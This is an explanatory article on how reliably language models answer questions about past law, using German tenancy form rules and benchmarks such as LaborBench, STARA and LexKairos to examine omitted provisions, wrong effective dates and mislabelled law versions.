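# How reliably language models answer questions about past law

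## What a historical legal question asks

A historical legal question is one whose answer depends on the law as it stood at an earlier date. A tax adviser may need to know which deductions existed in 2019, a defence lawyer may need the wording of an offence on the day of the alleged act, and a tenant may need the rules that applied to a letter sent last winter. People now ask such questions of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 558 attorneys in Bavaria, in which 73.1% of those who used or planned to use AI tools named legal research as a use.

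Experiments can show how far people can trust a model's answers, but which answers are right is a legal question. One German tenancy rule illustrates most of the difficulty in answering it.

### One email, two answers

When a German landlord ends a lease with proper notice, the tenant can object and demand that the lease continue if moving out would be an unjustifiable hardship. Section 574b of the German Civil Code sets the form and deadline for that objection. The tenant had to object "in writing" until the end of 2024, but "text form" has been enough since 1 January 2025.

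The Code defines both terms elsewhere. In the English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice, written form (section 126) means a document that its issuer signs by hand. An electronic document can replace it, but only with a qualified electronic signature (section 126a), which an ordinary email lacks. Text form (section 126b) requires only a readable declaration that names the person making it, on a medium that lets the recipient store and reproduce it unchanged. An email meets that test. According to the lawyer Christopher Weidt, a WhatsApp message does too, but a voice message does not, because nobody can read it (*Das Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz IV in der Wohn- und Gewerberaummiete*, 2025).

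Prior and colleagues built a test question on this change. Landlord V gives notice on 10 February 2025. Tenant M cannot find another flat and objects by email on 20 February. V rejects the objection because it did not arrive as a hand-signed letter. Answering the question requires dating the act whose form is in dispute (M's objection, 20 February 2025), finding the wording in force on that day ("in text form"), and checking whether the email satisfies it. The email does, so the objection is valid.

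If the whole story took place a year earlier and M sent the same email on 20 February 2024, V would win the point. The wording in force on that date was "in writing", the email has neither a handwritten nor a qualified electronic signature, and under section 125 a declaration without the form that a statute prescribes is void. M would have to send a signed letter before the deadline, which normally falls two months before the lease ends.

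The change can also hurt landlords. The two-month deadline binds the tenant only if the landlord has explained in good time how and by when to object. Weidt points out that a landlord who still uses an old template telling tenants to object "in writing" has given a defective explanation, so the tenant may wait until the first hearing of the eviction case to object.

The example also depends on picking the right event. Suppose the landlord gave notice in November 2024 and the tenant emailed an objection in January 2025. Prior and colleagues apply the version of the law in force when the tenant made the declaration, so on their reading the email is valid, even though the landlord gave notice under the old law. The date that determines which version applies is the governing date, and using the date of the landlord's letter instead would give the wrong answer. A declaration to an absent person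 takes effect when it reaches them, and an email sent at 22:35 normally counts as arriving the next day at the earliest, so it is arguable which version applies to an objection emailed late on New Year's Eve 2024.

### The dates of a law

The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act (*Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, 2024), which changed section 574b, has several dates, although people usually speak of a law as having one. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed it on 26 September 2024. The Federal President signed it on 23 October, and the Federal Law Gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) published it on 29 October.

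The effective date, the day on which the change began to have legal force, is different from all of these. The act does not state one for section 574b. Under the general rule in Article 74, the act takes effect on the first day of the quarter after publication, and the reader has to work out that this means 1 January 2025. If the act had been published in January 2025, the date would have been 1 April. Article 74 also lists exceptions, which bring the number of different effective dates to eleven, from 1 January 2024 (a backdated change to the law on pension overviews) to 1 January 2030. Haufe, a German publisher of professional guidance, says the act took effect on 1 January 2025, which is correct for the tenancy rule it is discussing but wrong for much of the rest of the act.

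The gap between when a law passes and when it takes effect can mislead a careful reader. In a September 2024 paper, the judge Astrid Siegmund explains that tenants must object to a termination in writing and that text form will be enough in future (Siegmund (2024), in *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses*). Both statements were correct that month, but the first describes a rule that no longer applies, so repeating it today without its date would be wrong.

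A law also has a period of "applicability", during which events must occur for the law to govern them. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) distinguishes this period from entry into force, with the example of a tax statute that is in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. In the German act, new rules on the records that companies keep of their transfer prices (the prices at which related companies trade with each other) came into force on 30 October 2024. A separate clause postponed their application to 1 January 2025 and kept the version of 31 December 2022 in use until then, so for two months the text in force differed from the text that applied.

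The last date in a law's history is the date of its repeal. The same act repealed an East German regulation of March 1990 on craft cooperatives, which had stayed in force for more than thirty years after reunification. Repeal normally ends a rule only for the future, so what people did under the rule while it was in force can still come before a court.

A version of a provision is its wording between one amendment and the next. In de Martim's model, each version runs from the event that created it up to the event that ended it. A rewording ends one version and starts another, an insertion only starts one, and a repeal only ends one. The model tracks every article and paragraph separately, which matters because amendments are usually small. The 2024 act, for example, replaced a single term in section 574b and left the two-month deadline unchanged.

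The gazette printed that change as an instruction to replace one German word with two others. To read the law as continuous prose, people use a consolidated text, in which an editor has worked all amendments into the wording. Each consolidated text shows the law as of one date, and outdated versions stay in circulation. For example, FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, hosts a copy of the Federal Ministry of Justice translation that includes amendments only to August 2021 and still says tenants must object in writing. Past versions can also be hard to find when someone needs them. Prior and colleagues found when they built their test that Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of past versions in machine-readable form, so they used buzer.de, a privately run website.

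### Which version governs a case

Courts usually decide disputes long after the events, and the law may have changed in between. The starting rule is non-retroactivity: the version in force at the time of the decisive events governs, whatever the date of the judgment. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, give the example of a Chinese court that in 2023 hears a dispute over a guarantee from 2016. China's Civil Code took effect in between, in 2021, yet the court starts from the law of 2016. (Language models tend to go for the newer law here.)

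The rule has exceptions, so knowing when something happened is not enough to determine which law applies. Huang and colleagues note that newer provisions may apply retroactively to fill a gap in the earlier law or to better protect the parties' rights. In criminal law, many countries apply a milder statute to the defendant even if it came into force after the act.

Legislatures often settle the matter with a transitional clause, a provision that fixes which cases stay under the old version and for how long. Section 574b has none, but there is a detailed one for commercial leases, which the same act also moved from written form to text form. For a lease that began before 2025, the written-form rule continued to apply up to and including 1 January 2026, unless the parties agreed a change to the lease on or after 1 January 2025, in which case the new rule applied from that agreement. Suppose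 two shop leases date from 2018, and the parties to one of them changed the rent in March 2025. On 1 July 2025, that lease is under text form and the other is still under written form. The difference has financial consequences, because a long lease that lacks the required form runs for an indefinite period, and either side can then end it by ordinary notice.

Transitional clauses can also extend new law to old facts. The act cut how long businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight, and it applied the shorter period to existing invoices whose ten years had not yet run out on 31 December 2024. The change applied to banks, insurers and securities firms a year later.

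The law can also change while its text stays the same. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and ended the federal constitutional right to abortion. The text of the Fourteenth Amendment, on which *Roe* was based, has not changed since 1868, so an archive of the Constitution's text would not show the 2022 change. A new statute usually governs only later events, but American courts normally apply a new ruling to all open cases, including those about earlier events. The questions "What did the courts hold in 2021?" and "What law will a court apply today to something that happened in 2021?" can therefore have different answers.

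Conversely, a statute's wording can change when the law hardly does. Since 1 January 2025, section 556 of the German Civil Code has expressly given tenants the right to inspect the receipts behind their service charges. Courts had already derived that right from another section, and Weidt finds little new in the change. Someone who dated the right from its first appearance in the statute would place it years too late.

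### Where old law still decides cases

The most ordinary historical legal questions are about tax. Authorities assess a year's income under the rules for that year, and audits and appeals may continue long after parliament has changed those rules.

In criminal cases, the law at the time of the act decides whether there was an offence, and the procedural rules in force when the police acted decide whether they acted lawfully. Prior and colleagues give the example of a traffic stop on 3 March 2017, when a German officer ordered a blood sample from a driver who smelled of alcohol, although a judge was on duty and could have ruled on it. The order was unlawful because the exception that lets police order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases did not take effect until 24 August 2017. Someone who consulted only the current text would conclude that the order was lawful.

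Answering a question about a limitation period, the deadline for bringing a claim or a prosecution, often requires two versions of the law. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot revive a prosecution by extending the deadline after it has passed. A lawyer therefore has to reconstruct the old deadline to determine whether it had passed before the extension.

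In some American disputes, history is itself the legal test. Since *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), a government defending a gun law against a Second Amendment challenge has to show that the law fits the nation's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Lawyers on both sides search for eighteenth- and nineteenth-century statutes, most of them long repealed, and missing one may change the outcome.

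### Four kinds of question

Questions about past law fall into four kinds, and a complete answer to one kind can be badly incomplete for another.

| Question | Example from the 2024 act | What a complete answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| What did the law say on a given date? | What form did a tenant's objection need on 1 June 2023? | The wording in force that day, the period for which it ran, and any transitional clause or court ruling that altered its effect |
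| When did the law change? | When did an email become enough? | The effective date of that particular provision, the act that changed it, the wording before and after, and the events to which the new wording applies |
| Which provisions applied? | Which provisions of the Civil Code moved from written form to text form? | Every provision, each with its own dates and transitional clause |
| Which source proves it? | Where can a court check the change to section 574b? | A real source that contains the claim, with a reference exact enough to find the passage |

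The third question is the hardest to check. Article 14 of the act switches nine provisions of the Civil Code to text form, on matters from club meetings to farm leases. An answer that named only sections 574b and 578 would be accurate but would leave out the other seven. A reader who looked up both sections would find no error, and would notice the omission only if they already had the full list or read the act.

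For the fourth question, a source has to support the exact point at issue. Article 14, number 6, proves the change of wording in section 574b but not its date. Proving the date requires Article 74 and the gazette's day of publication. Haufe's summary and Weidt's paper report both the change and its date correctly and help readers find the law, but a court that wanted proof would consult the gazette.

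### How a language model answers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts well how the texts in an enormous collection continue. Whatever the model has learned about section 574b is stored in the parameters along with everything else it has learned, and they contain no dated copy of the Civil Code that it could look up. A model that answers from memory generates its answer from these parameters, and it can produce a wrong date as fluently as a right one.

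After training, this knowledge is fixed. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in mid-2024 would have been trained on years of commentary saying that tenants must object in writing and, at most, the draft of the new act. Asked about M's email of February 2025, it would probably answer in the landlord's favor. A later cutoff creates a different problem, because the training data then includes both rules, in papers like Siegmund's and Weidt's, and the model has to match the right rule to the date in the question.

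Retrieval is the usual remedy for a model's fixed knowledge. Before the model answers, a search program fetches documents from the web or a chosen collection and adds them to the question for the model to use. When the law changes, the new text only has to be added where the search will find it, and nobody has to retrain the model. But a search for section 574b will most likely return the section as it stands today. That text is authentic and correctly quoted, but it is the wrong version for an email sent in February 2024. To find the right version, the search must use a database that stores each version's period of validity, and a person or program must first work out the governing date.

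## Missed provisions and incomplete lists

An omission is a provision, amendment or decision that a complete answer needed and the model left out. It is harder to notice than an invention because every sentence of the answer can still be true. A reader can detect an invented section by looking it up, but has to repeat the search the model was supposed to do to find a missing one.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference outside law. They planted errors in answer keys and had language models review the keys. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Subtracting the false alarm rate on error-free keys left a detection rate of 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the figure for omissions could be due to chance.

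In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts flagged incomplete answers to questions about scholarly work without being told to look for them. Some of those answers seemed plausible but were useless in practice. Someone who asks a model about past law usually lacks the knowledge to notice what an answer leaves out.

### Recall, precision and F1

Recall measures how much an answer leaves out, and precision measures how much of what it contains is right:

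$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct items in the answer}}{\text{all correct items that exist}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct items in the answer}}{\text{all items in the answer}}$$

F1 combines the two into one number, which stays close to the lower of them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An answer that names only two of the nine provisions that the German act moved to text form has a precision of 2/2 = 1, a recall of 2/9 = 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36. An answer that names all nine and nine wrong ones has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Most lawyers would also prefer the second answer, because striking out nine wrong provisions is easier than finding seven missing ones.

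Recall is much harder to measure. To estimate precision, a researcher can take a random sample of the answer and check each item. To measure recall, the researcher needs a complete list of the correct items, and someone has to have made one. (For free-text answers, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses a collection of documents instead, on the assumption that it holds all the key information.)

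### A reference list from the Department of Labor

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance under a common federal framework. The federal Department of Labor publishes an annual comparison of the state laws, with some 200 pages of tables that about half a dozen lawyers work on for roughly six months. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition into a test called LaborBench, with about 3,700 questions, such as whether a given state lets claimants have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

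Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the yes-or-no questions. A wrong "no" is an omission, and a wrong "yes" is a false addition. Answering from memory, the models had an average recall of 0.52 and precision of 0.45. When a search program gave them the five sections of state law that best matched each question, recall rose to 0.81 but precision only to 0.57.

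In almost a fifth of cases, the model judged that none of the five sections was relevant, and recall in those cases was 0.12. Hariri and Ho had told the models to infer "no" when no source seemed relevant, so when the search missed a law, the model usually answered that the state had no such law, and the user could not tell this answer from a correct "no".

### Three research tools on 1,647 questions

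*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested three tools built for legal surveys on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Two are commercial, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, and their makers advertise surveys of all fifty states. The third, STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), comes from Stanford.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
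| "Yes" to every question | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Models from 2024 with retrieval | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| STARA, after corrections to the reference list | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy (the share of all answers that are right), but they make opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to most questions, so it missed few provisions, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave far fewer wrong yes answers but missed 71% of the provisions on the government's list. Its survey would look cleaner but be more dangerous to rely on. A lawyer could check the entries in Westlaw AI's survey and delete the wrong ones, but checking the entries in Lexis+ AI's survey wouldn't reveal the missing provisions.

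The figures in the table's retrieval row match the average that Hariri and Ho report, although Afane and colleagues describe them as the best result from the earlier study. The best combinations in that study reached an accuracy of 72% and an F1 of 0.69.

Afane and colleagues give the strategy of always answering "yes" an F1 of 67% in their table and 73% in their text. The table above uses 67%, which follows from a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, but even that may be too high. Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" 596 times at a precision of 0.50, so it must have correctly answered "yes" about 596 times. Its recall of 0.91 then implies that the correct answer was "yes" for about 655 questions, or 40% of the total. The same calculation gives 40% for STARA and 45% for Lexis+ AI. At those rates, always answering "yes" would have an F1 of only 57% to 62%. Afane and colleagues conclude that both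 commercial tools did worse than this strategy, but that is doubtful for Westlaw AI.

### How STARA works

Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, built STARA to find every provision in a legal code that meets a given description. It works in five steps:

1. A parser splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one sits in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then joins or splits these units into pieces of about 1,000 words. Pieces under 100 words often lacked context, and pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model.
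2. The program adds to each piece what a reader needs to understand it: the headings above it, definitions from elsewhere in the code, the opening words of any sentence that runs across several numbered items, and later text that qualifies it.
3. The user describes which provisions count, with examples if they wish, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria.
4. A keyword filter selects the candidates, typically several thousand provisions. The user can also skip the filter and pay for the model to read the whole code.
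5. A language model (Llama 3.3 70B in the 2025 tests) reads the candidates one at a time, decides whether each meets the criteria, gives its reason and extracts the details the user wants.

One item in the US Code shows why the second step matters. On its own, the item mentions only "efficiencies or cost savings" from a transfer of agencies to "the Corporation". The sentence it belongs to begins further up, and those opening words show that the item is part of a plan the President must send to Congress within 120 days. Without them, a search for reports that Congress has ordered would probably miss the item.

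The fifth step probably explains most of STARA's recall, because it replaces one hard task, writing out a complete list, with thousands of easier judgments. Chen and colleagues found a large difference between the two tasks even when all the items were in the prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-72B lists of 15 words and asked which ones met a simple condition, such as containing a double letter. Its F1 was 0.48 when it had to write out the matching words and 0.77 when it judged them one by one. For GPT-5.1, the gap almost disappeared once the model could reason before answering, so newer models may have less trouble with short lists. A legal code is much longer, and most of it will not be in the prompt.

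Surani and colleagues compared the two approaches on federal crimes, which are scattered over some 1,500 sections of the US Code. A 2019 survey had listed 1,469 of those sections. STARA found 99.8% of them and another 514, with a precision of 98%. The general research assistants of the time, which search the web and write a report, did far worse, even in the best of three attempts. OpenAI's Deep Research returned 84 provisions, of which 88% were real crimes, but it found only 4.4% of the known ones. Google's version returned 282 provisions and found 14.4% of the known ones.

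When Surani and colleagues gave the model the text of each provision without the added context or improved instructions, precision fell to 0.58 but recall stayed at 0.99. They suspect that provisions that look like crimes are easy to spot but hard to tell from civil penalties. Recall may therefore be lower in other subjects, as it was on the unemployment questions.

STARA reads exhaustively, so a fifty-state survey on one question takes it about 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once. The commercial tools take minutes. STARA is also in closed beta, and researchers and policymakers have to ask for access, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

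### Ten states or fifteen

Some states let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits. The Department of Labor listed ten states with such a self-employment program or a law authorizing one. STARA found nine of the ten and listed five others: California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington.

Measured against the government's list, the five others are errors. But Afane and colleagues checked the statutes and found that all five belonged on it. Maryland and Vermont had active programs, California and Washington had authorizing laws without an active program, and Minnesota had an equivalent program under another name. The corrected list has fifteen states, and STARA's scores change as follows:

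| | Original list (10 states) | Corrected list (15 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 9/10 = 0.90 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Precision | 9/14 = 0.64 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The calculation assumes that STARA named no other states, which agrees with the total of 14 that Afane and colleagues report. It also assumes that STARA and the government's lawyers did not both miss a sixteenth state. Whether Minnesota belongs on the list is a matter of judgment. If an equivalent program does not count, the corrected list has 14 states, and STARA's recall and precision are both 13/14, or 0.93.

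The government's list, scored the same way, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/15, or 0.67. On this question, the lawyers' list was less complete than STARA's. Lexis+ AI found six of the original ten states and two of the five additions, for a recall of 8/15, or 0.53.

Across all the questions, STARA gave 181 yes answers that contradicted the government's list. Afane and colleagues checked them all and found that 135 were correct, which raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Of the other 46, 44 were errors of reasoning and two cited the law of the wrong state. The government's list had gaps on nine of the 31 questions for Michigan, but on none for Arizona or Kentucky.

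The 92% is less certain than the 83%. Nobody systematically rechecked the cases in which STARA and the government's lawyers both answered "no", so provisions that both overlooked still count as correct answers. Some of STARA's developers also helped judge its disputed answers. Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, and they report such checks for only a few questions. On five of those questions, 11 of Westlaw AI's 84 apparent false yeses and 5 of Lexis+ AI's 13 turned out to be right. A fair comparison between the tools therefore uses 83%, 58% and 64%.

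Other official lists have similar gaps. The Clerk of the House of Representatives' list of reports that federal agencies owe Congress covers 1,449 sections of the US Code. Surani and colleagues found 6,814 such sections with STARA, and 96% of a sample they checked were correct, so the Clerk's list covers little more than a fifth of the total. Two San Francisco city employees who spent about two hours searching part of the city's code for commissions found 60% and 86% of the ones already known. A model that copied any of these lists would repeat its omissions and still get a perfect score on a test that used the list as the answer key.

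### Why provisions go missing

The keyword filter was a major cause of STARA's own omissions. It missed 69 provisions on the government's list, and 24 of them came from only two questions. One asked whether a person who seeks only part-time work can claim benefits, and the other asked whether a state covers more nonprofit organizations than federal law requires. States word these rules in many ways. If a provision contained none of the expected words, the filter removed it before it reached the model.

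Some rules were not in the collection. Utah, Oregon and Nevada accept a search for part-time work under regulations or administrative policy. The government's lawyers had consulted those sources, but STARA searched only statutes, so its "no" was wrong about the law of those states even though it was correct for the statutes.

The government's lawyers missed provisions for related reasons. Afane and colleagues point to key terms that differ from state to state and to rules that appear in definitions or cross-references, where people building a table easily overlook them.

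Rules are also easy to miss when a statute states them as exceptions. The largest group of gaps in the government's list concerned when a state lets recipients keep overpaid benefits. For California, the list gave only financial hardship. But Section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code makes the recipient liable for the overpayment "unless" one of several conditions applies. One condition, which never uses the word "waive", is that the recipient was not at fault and recovery would be unfair. Another covers overpayments that an employer induced. Reading an exception hastily can also produce a false "yes". Utah does not charge the recipient attorney fees when the state's own mistake caused the overpayment, but the recipient still has to repay the money.

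Limits on question length contributed more to false yeses than to omissions. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters. For a question about farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI received more than 1,500 characters of explanation, including what counts as a farm, while Westlaw AI received a short summary, so its score partly reflects the limit. The test may also have contained a mistake. Afane and colleagues write that all the tools received the same questions, but beside the question on alcohol and drug testing they print a Westlaw AI prompt about which employers count when a worker loses benefits for gross misconduct. If they used that prompt, some of the answers they counted as Westlaw AI's errors were answers to a different question.

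Lexis+ AI may have omitted provisions because each request covered so many states. Input length does not explain the omissions, since the tool accepted 5,000 characters. Afane and colleagues rechecked 24 of its answers by asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Twelve answers changed, eight of them from "no" to "yes", and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking about a few jurisdictions at a time finds provisions that a full survey misses.

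### From many states to many dates

All these tests compare many jurisdictions at a single point in time. Hariri and Ho call this a cross-sectional survey and distinguish it from a longitudinal one, which covers several points in time. A question about how one provision changed between 1990 and today is longitudinal, and a complete answer lists every amendment.

Several of the problems should carry over. A keyword filter can miss an old version of a provision because the wording was different then. A failed search can be reported as "the provision was not amended". An editor's list of amendments may also be incomplete.

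A tool that reads every section of today's code, as STARA can, will not find a provision that the legislature has since removed. Surani and colleagues took repealed and expired provisions out of their reference lists for federal crimes and reports before they measured recall, so a recall of 99.8% does not measure how well the tool finds old law. To compile an amendment history, the tool would have to read either every past version of the code or every amending act.

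Some expired rules do remain in the current text, and they caused many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors. Michigan's code still contains a way of calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. STARA reported it as Michigan's method, and Afane and colleagues marked the answer wrong, though it would have been right for a claim from 1999. Vermont's code still includes an extended-benefits wage requirement that applied to benefit years from January 1988 to March 1993. A survey of past law needs to include these provisions and the dates each one covered.

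Storing the full text of a code at each date makes it possible to look up the text for a given day. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains that it also produces many near-identical copies of every provision that did not change. A search that returns the five best matches could then return five copies of the same wording and miss the one version that differs. Dated copies also do not guarantee that a system can reconstruct which events changed the text.

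Direct tests of amendment histories are hard to find. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) covers 13 amendment versions of Chinese criminal and procedural law from 2000 to 2025, with each provision marked with its period of validity. It tests whether models can recite a provision as it stood at a given time, which they can do well without being able to list all the versions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests completeness, but not in law. Its 1,094 questions each have more than one documented answer, much as a ruling may overrule several earlier cases at once. Models often recalled one answer without the others. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave every answer for 52% of the questions, while small models averaged 5%.

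The closest test on past law comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave models the facts of decided cases and compared the sections they cited with those in the court's reasoning. As of 13 November 2026, 13 proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, missed 12% to 31% of the sections the court relied on (a recall of 0.69 to 0.88), even with a tool that searched the law in force on the day of the decision. Their precision was only 0.36 to 0.61, partly because they also cited related sections that the court had not needed.

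In a separate experiment in the same study, 13 open-weight models found 40% of the sections that the courts had used when they could search only current statutes, and 48% when they could search the law in force at the time. The current statutes did not include repealed laws, so the models could not have found those by searching. Many of the models searched rarely or not at all, which helps explain why both figures are so low.

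Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades which version of a law a model uses. In their own test, a model has to identify the sections that governed one case on one date, so it could do well and still be unable to give the full history of a single section.

When a model lists the changes to a law, an omission usually makes another statement false. Suppose parliament reworded a section in 2005, 2010 and 2015, and the model leaves out 2010. The 2005 wording then appears to have been in force for ten years instead of five, and anyone who uses the list to decide a case from 2012 will apply the wrong text.

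## Wrong effective dates and version names

A list of amendments can be complete and still mislead if one of its dates is wrong. Questions about when a law took effect, or which version was in force on a given day, mainly test a model's recall because they don't require analysis of a case. Recall varies greatly by country. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that most open-weight models can recall almost no Thai law when they aren't given the legal text, and that extra training on Thai or legal material barely helped. Half of the 156,650 Thai decisions in the study cite law that has since changed.

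### Three questions about one law

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested eight models on Chinese law. Three of the nine tasks in this August 2026 benchmark concern the statutes themselves. A program generated the questions from records of when each statute was published, took effect and changed, and the researchers then checked them by hand. Their examples all use China's Arbitration Law:

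| Task | Number of questions | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the effective date | 485 | When did the Arbitration Law (2009 Amendment) come into effect? | 27 August 2009 |
| Name the version | 452 | Which version of the Arbitration Law was in force on 2 March 1998? | Arbitration Law of the People's Republic of China |
| Check the status | 480 | Was the Arbitration Law in force on 25 July 1995? | No |

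The answer to the naming question has no year because, under the prompt's instructions, a name without a label means the original version. The status question is set between August 1994, when China's legislature passed the law, and 1 September 1995, when it took effect.

Version labels can mislead for the same reason. They use the year the legislature passed the change. The 2017 amendment of the Arbitration Law took effect only on 1 January 2018, so the 2009 version was still in force in November 2017.

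The models answered from memory, once directly and once after writing out intermediate steps (extended reasoning). The table gives the share of correct answers without and with reasoning.

| Model | Effective date | Version name | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% → 80.6% | 60.0% → 58.6% | 66.9% → 90.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.8% → 85.8% | 59.5% → 60.6% | 64.2% → 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5% → 85.4% | 45.6% → 57.7% | 60.8% → 90.8% |
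| LegalOne-8B (trained on legal data) | 43.7% → 74.2% | 24.6% → 47.1% | 54.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0% → 59.0% | 40.0% → 37.4% | 49.2% → 78.9% |

### Why reasoning helps with one task and not the other

Without reasoning, the status scores are poor. GPT-5.4 answered only 66.9% of the questions correctly, when random yes-or-no guessing would get about half right. Yet it could recall almost four in five effective dates, so it apparently had much of the information and failed to use it. Reasoning may help because it lets a model write down when the version began and ended and compare those dates with the one in the question. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the large gains of all five models.

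Small mistakes also matter less on status questions. A model that puts a law's effective date a month too late will still answer correctly for every day outside that month, but it will get no credit on the effective-date task.

Naming the version is harder because the question doesn't supply the label. The model has to recall which versions exist, pick the right one and write its label exactly. No model scored above 61%. Reasoning doesn't help much if the model hasn't memorized the label, but it almost doubled LegalOne-8B's score and raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 12 points. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash stayed flat, and these models may have reached a limit that the weaker ones had not.

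Qwen3.5-9B did worse with reasoning because, in 58 of its 452 responses, the reasoning used up the 8,000-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word) before the model gave an answer. Among the responses it finished, about 43% were correct, slightly more than without reasoning.

Instructing two older models without a built-in reasoning mode to think step by step mostly lowered their scores. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 12.8% to 4.2% on version names, and DISC-LawLLM-7B fell from 24.7% to 13.6% on effective dates.

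### The right law with the wrong label

Li and colleagues sorted the errors on the naming task by whether the model got the law or the label wrong. On average, 85% of errors had the right law and the wrong label. They divided these label errors into types for GPT-5.4 and LegalOne-8B. The two most informative types are missing labels, where the model gave only the law's name although an amended version was in force, and added labels, where the model attached a label although the original version was in force.

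| Share of label errors | GPT-5.4, without → with reasoning | LegalOne-8B, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing label | 59.5% → 30.3% | 0.6% → 50.2% |
| Added label | 8.3% → 18.7% | 53.0% → 17.6% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave a specific version label more often and LegalOne-8B less often. LegalOne-8B also made far fewer errors overall. GPT-5.4 made about as many errors as before, but more of them named a specific wrong version. That is arguably worse for the user, because a precise label looks as if someone has checked it, whereas a law's name alone can prompt the user to ask which version is meant.

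The added labels that Li and colleagues call "hallucinated tags" can name real versions of a law. By their definition, "Arbitration Law (2009 Amendment)" counts as hallucinated when the question asks about 1998. In that case, the model has replaced an older law with a newer one.

### How much of the error is a matter of form

The scoring requires the exact label, which raises the error rate. Suppose the question asks about 2012, when the 2009 amendment was in force, and the model answers "Arbitration Law of the People's Republic of China". Under the prompt's rule, that label refers to the original version, so the answer is wrong. The answer alone does not show whether the model chose the wrong version or chose the right one and did not follow the labelling rule.

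The reported figures put an upper limit on how much missing labels lowered the scores. GPT-5.4 made 181 errors without reasoning, and at most 59.5% of them, or 108, were missing labels. Counting all of those as correct would raise its score from 60% to 84%. With reasoning, its score would rise from 59% to no more than 71%. Both limits are too high, since GPT-5.4 probably gave some of the bare names because it treated the original version as still in force.

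Some of the remaining label errors are more serious than others. In Chinese usage, an "amendment" changes particular articles, while a "revision" reissues the whole text. A lawyer given the wrong term with the right year will normally still find the right version, but one given the wrong year may not. A fairer test would require the version's period of validity along with its name, and any answer that identifies the right text would get credit.

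### Reciting the wording of a version

Someone who knows which version of a law applies still needs its text, and *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether models could supply it. The benchmark covers all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions, divided into 64,849 entries down to numbered items within a paragraph. In one task, the model is given a passage and its version and has to identify the article, paragraph and item number. In the other, it is given the number and has to recite the text.

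Doubao-1.5-Pro did best of the ten models, identifying the right article 58.8% of the time, followed by DeepSeek-V3 (56.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (55.8%). Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth with only 24.1%. Average accuracy fell to about a third of its article-only level when models also had to identify the right paragraph. Courts cite the exact paragraph, so the stricter figure is closer to what a lawyer needs.

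The models were no better at reciting statutes. Doubao-1.5-Pro's text needed an average of 48 single-character changes to match the statute. On BLEU, a measure of shared phrases that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.45 and GPT-4o scored 0.018. The gap was much smaller on BERTScore, which compares meaning (0.81 against 0.59), so GPT-4o often conveyed some of the content but almost never reproduced the wording. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how models perform in late 2026.

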